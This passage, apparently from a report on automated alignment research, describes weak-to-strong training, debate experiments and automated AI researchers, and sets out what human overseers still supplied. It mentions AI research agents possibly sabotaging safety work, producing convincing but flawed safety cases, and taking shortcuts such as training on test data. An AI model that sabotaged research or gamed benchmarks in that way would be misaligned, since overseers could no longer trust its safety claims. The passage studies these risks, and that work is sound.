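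*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger remains even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Alignment research includes vague questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether the evidence for a model's safety is sufficient. Agents could produce a convincing safety case with a systematic error that neither they nor their human reviewers notice. Developers would then release an unsafe model, believing they had solved the problem.

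Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues studied only failures that existing tests can measure. They warn that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Their results are good evidence for automating work on known problems, but we can infer little from them about problems that nobody has yet thought to test for.

### What people still supplied

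In weak-to-strong training, the small supervisor was trained on correct labels. The researchers also balanced the datasets, and the confidence loss used that balance. They chose when to stop training without using correct answers, but needed those answers to measure how much better they could have done.

In the debate experiments, people chose questions with known answers and set the rules for arguing. People also judged the debates in some experiments, and in the 2026 comparison, human judges could use a debate in a way the weaker models could not.

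For the automated researchers, people decided which ten behaviours counted as failures and how much loss of other abilities was acceptable. They chose and validated the benchmarks, kept one hidden for each failure, and banned shortcuts such as training on test data. Language models did some of the scoring, including the Petri audits, so people also had to decide which of those models' judgements to trust.
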